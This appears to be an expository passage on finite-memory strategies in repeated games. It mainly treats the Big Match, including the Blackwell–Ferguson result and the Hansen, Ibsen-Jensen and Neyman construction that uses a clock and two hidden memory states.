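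Although a limit on the number of states can support cooperation, a preference for fewer states removes the threat that enforces it. If both players use the two-state machine, neither ever enters its defecting state, so each would rather drop that state and always cooperate. The other player could then gain by always defecting. Having both players defect in the first round as a test only postpones the problem, because after that round they no longer need the state they used for it.

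### The Big Match

Memory limits can also leave an agent defenseless against an opponent. In the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, an opponent secretly chooses 0 or 1 in each round and the agent tries to predict which. The agent gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then sees the opponent's choice. But the first time the agent predicts 1, its reward for that round becomes its reward in every later round.

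The opponent can hold the agent to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin each time. If the agent knows how many rounds there are, it can guarantee 1/2 without remembering anything that happened. With $k$ rounds left, it predicts 1 with probability $1/(k+1)$. Suppose this guarantees a total of $(k-1)/2$ from the rounds after the present one. If the opponent chooses 0, the agent expects

$$\frac{k}{k+1}\Big(1+\frac{k-1}{2}\Big)=\frac k2,$$

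and if the opponent chooses 1, it expects

$$\frac{1}{k+1}\,k+\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k-1}{2}=\frac k2.$$

With discounted rewards, one state is enough. The agent predicts 1 with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ in every round, or 1/11 for $\gamma=0.9$.

The difficulty arises when the agent wants a good average in every sufficiently long game without knowing how long the game will last. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that an agent with unlimited memory can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as it likes. It only needs to remember one number, the difference between how often the opponent has chosen 0 and 1.

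An agent whose only memory is a clock cannot guarantee a payoff above 0. The opponent can choose 0 until the agent has almost no remaining chance of ever predicting 1, then choose 1 forever. An agent that predicts 1 before the switch gets a payoff of 0 from then on, and one that never predicts 1 is wrong in every round after it.

An agent with finite memory and no clock also fails, even if it randomizes and hides its state. Suppose the opponent chooses 1 with a small probability $\delta$ in each round and 0 otherwise. Eventually, the agent almost certainly either predicts 1, in which case it is right with probability only $\delta$, or enters a set of states that it can never leave and in which it never predicts 1. After enough rounds, the opponent switches to 1 forever, so an agent in such a set gets 0 from then on. The agent's long-run average is therefore at most slightly more than $\delta$.

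Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2023), in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, proved that a clock and two memory states are together enough to come as close to 1/2 as desired. The clock divides the game into blocks of rounds. The agent starts each block in an alert state, in which it may predict 1, with a probability that rises toward the end of the block. Each time it sees the opponent choose 0, it switches with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$ to a passive state and predicts 0 for the rest of the block. It is therefore most likely to predict 1 when the opponent has been choosing 1.

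Let $s$ be the length of the block and $\alpha$ the share of 1s minus the share of 0s among the opponent's planned choices. If a correct prediction of 1 counts as $+1$ and a wrong one as $-(1-\varepsilon)$, the expected result of the block is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{(1-\alpha)s}-(1-\varepsilon)^s.$$

The second term limits the expected loss, whatever the opponent does. The blocks grow so that this term shrinks roughly like $1/i^{1+\varepsilon}$ in block $i$, so these losses have a finite sum. When $\alpha$ is at least $\varepsilon$, the first term is at least $1/i^{1-\varepsilon^2}$, so these gains have an infinite sum. An opponent who keeps favoring 1 in more than a negligible share of blocks would therefore eventually lose the bet. If the opponent does not favor 1, predicting 0 is right at least about half the time. Cover's four-state coin test also uses a clock to make one sum finite and the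 other infinite.

The construction is extremely slow. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, it guarantees an average of only 1/4 in long games, and the agent predicts 0 for more than $10^{23}$ rounds before it takes its first risk.

The agent must also hide its memory. An opponent who knew the state could choose 0 while the agent was alert and 1 while it was passive. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) proves that if the opponent can see the agent's memory, an agent with finitely many states cannot guarantee more than 0 in the long run, even with a clock. A deterministic update rule has the same weakness, because the opponent can calculate the state.

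A player whose memory grows slowly needs neither a clock nor a hidden memory. For every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, Hansen and colleagues constructed a nearly optimal policy that, with high probability, uses only on the order of $\log n$ memory states in the first $n$ rounds. The policy changes its memory rarely and at random. In the Big Match, a deterministic rule without a clock needs a number of states proportional to $n$. It is still unknown whether a clock and a finite hidden memory are enough in all such games.
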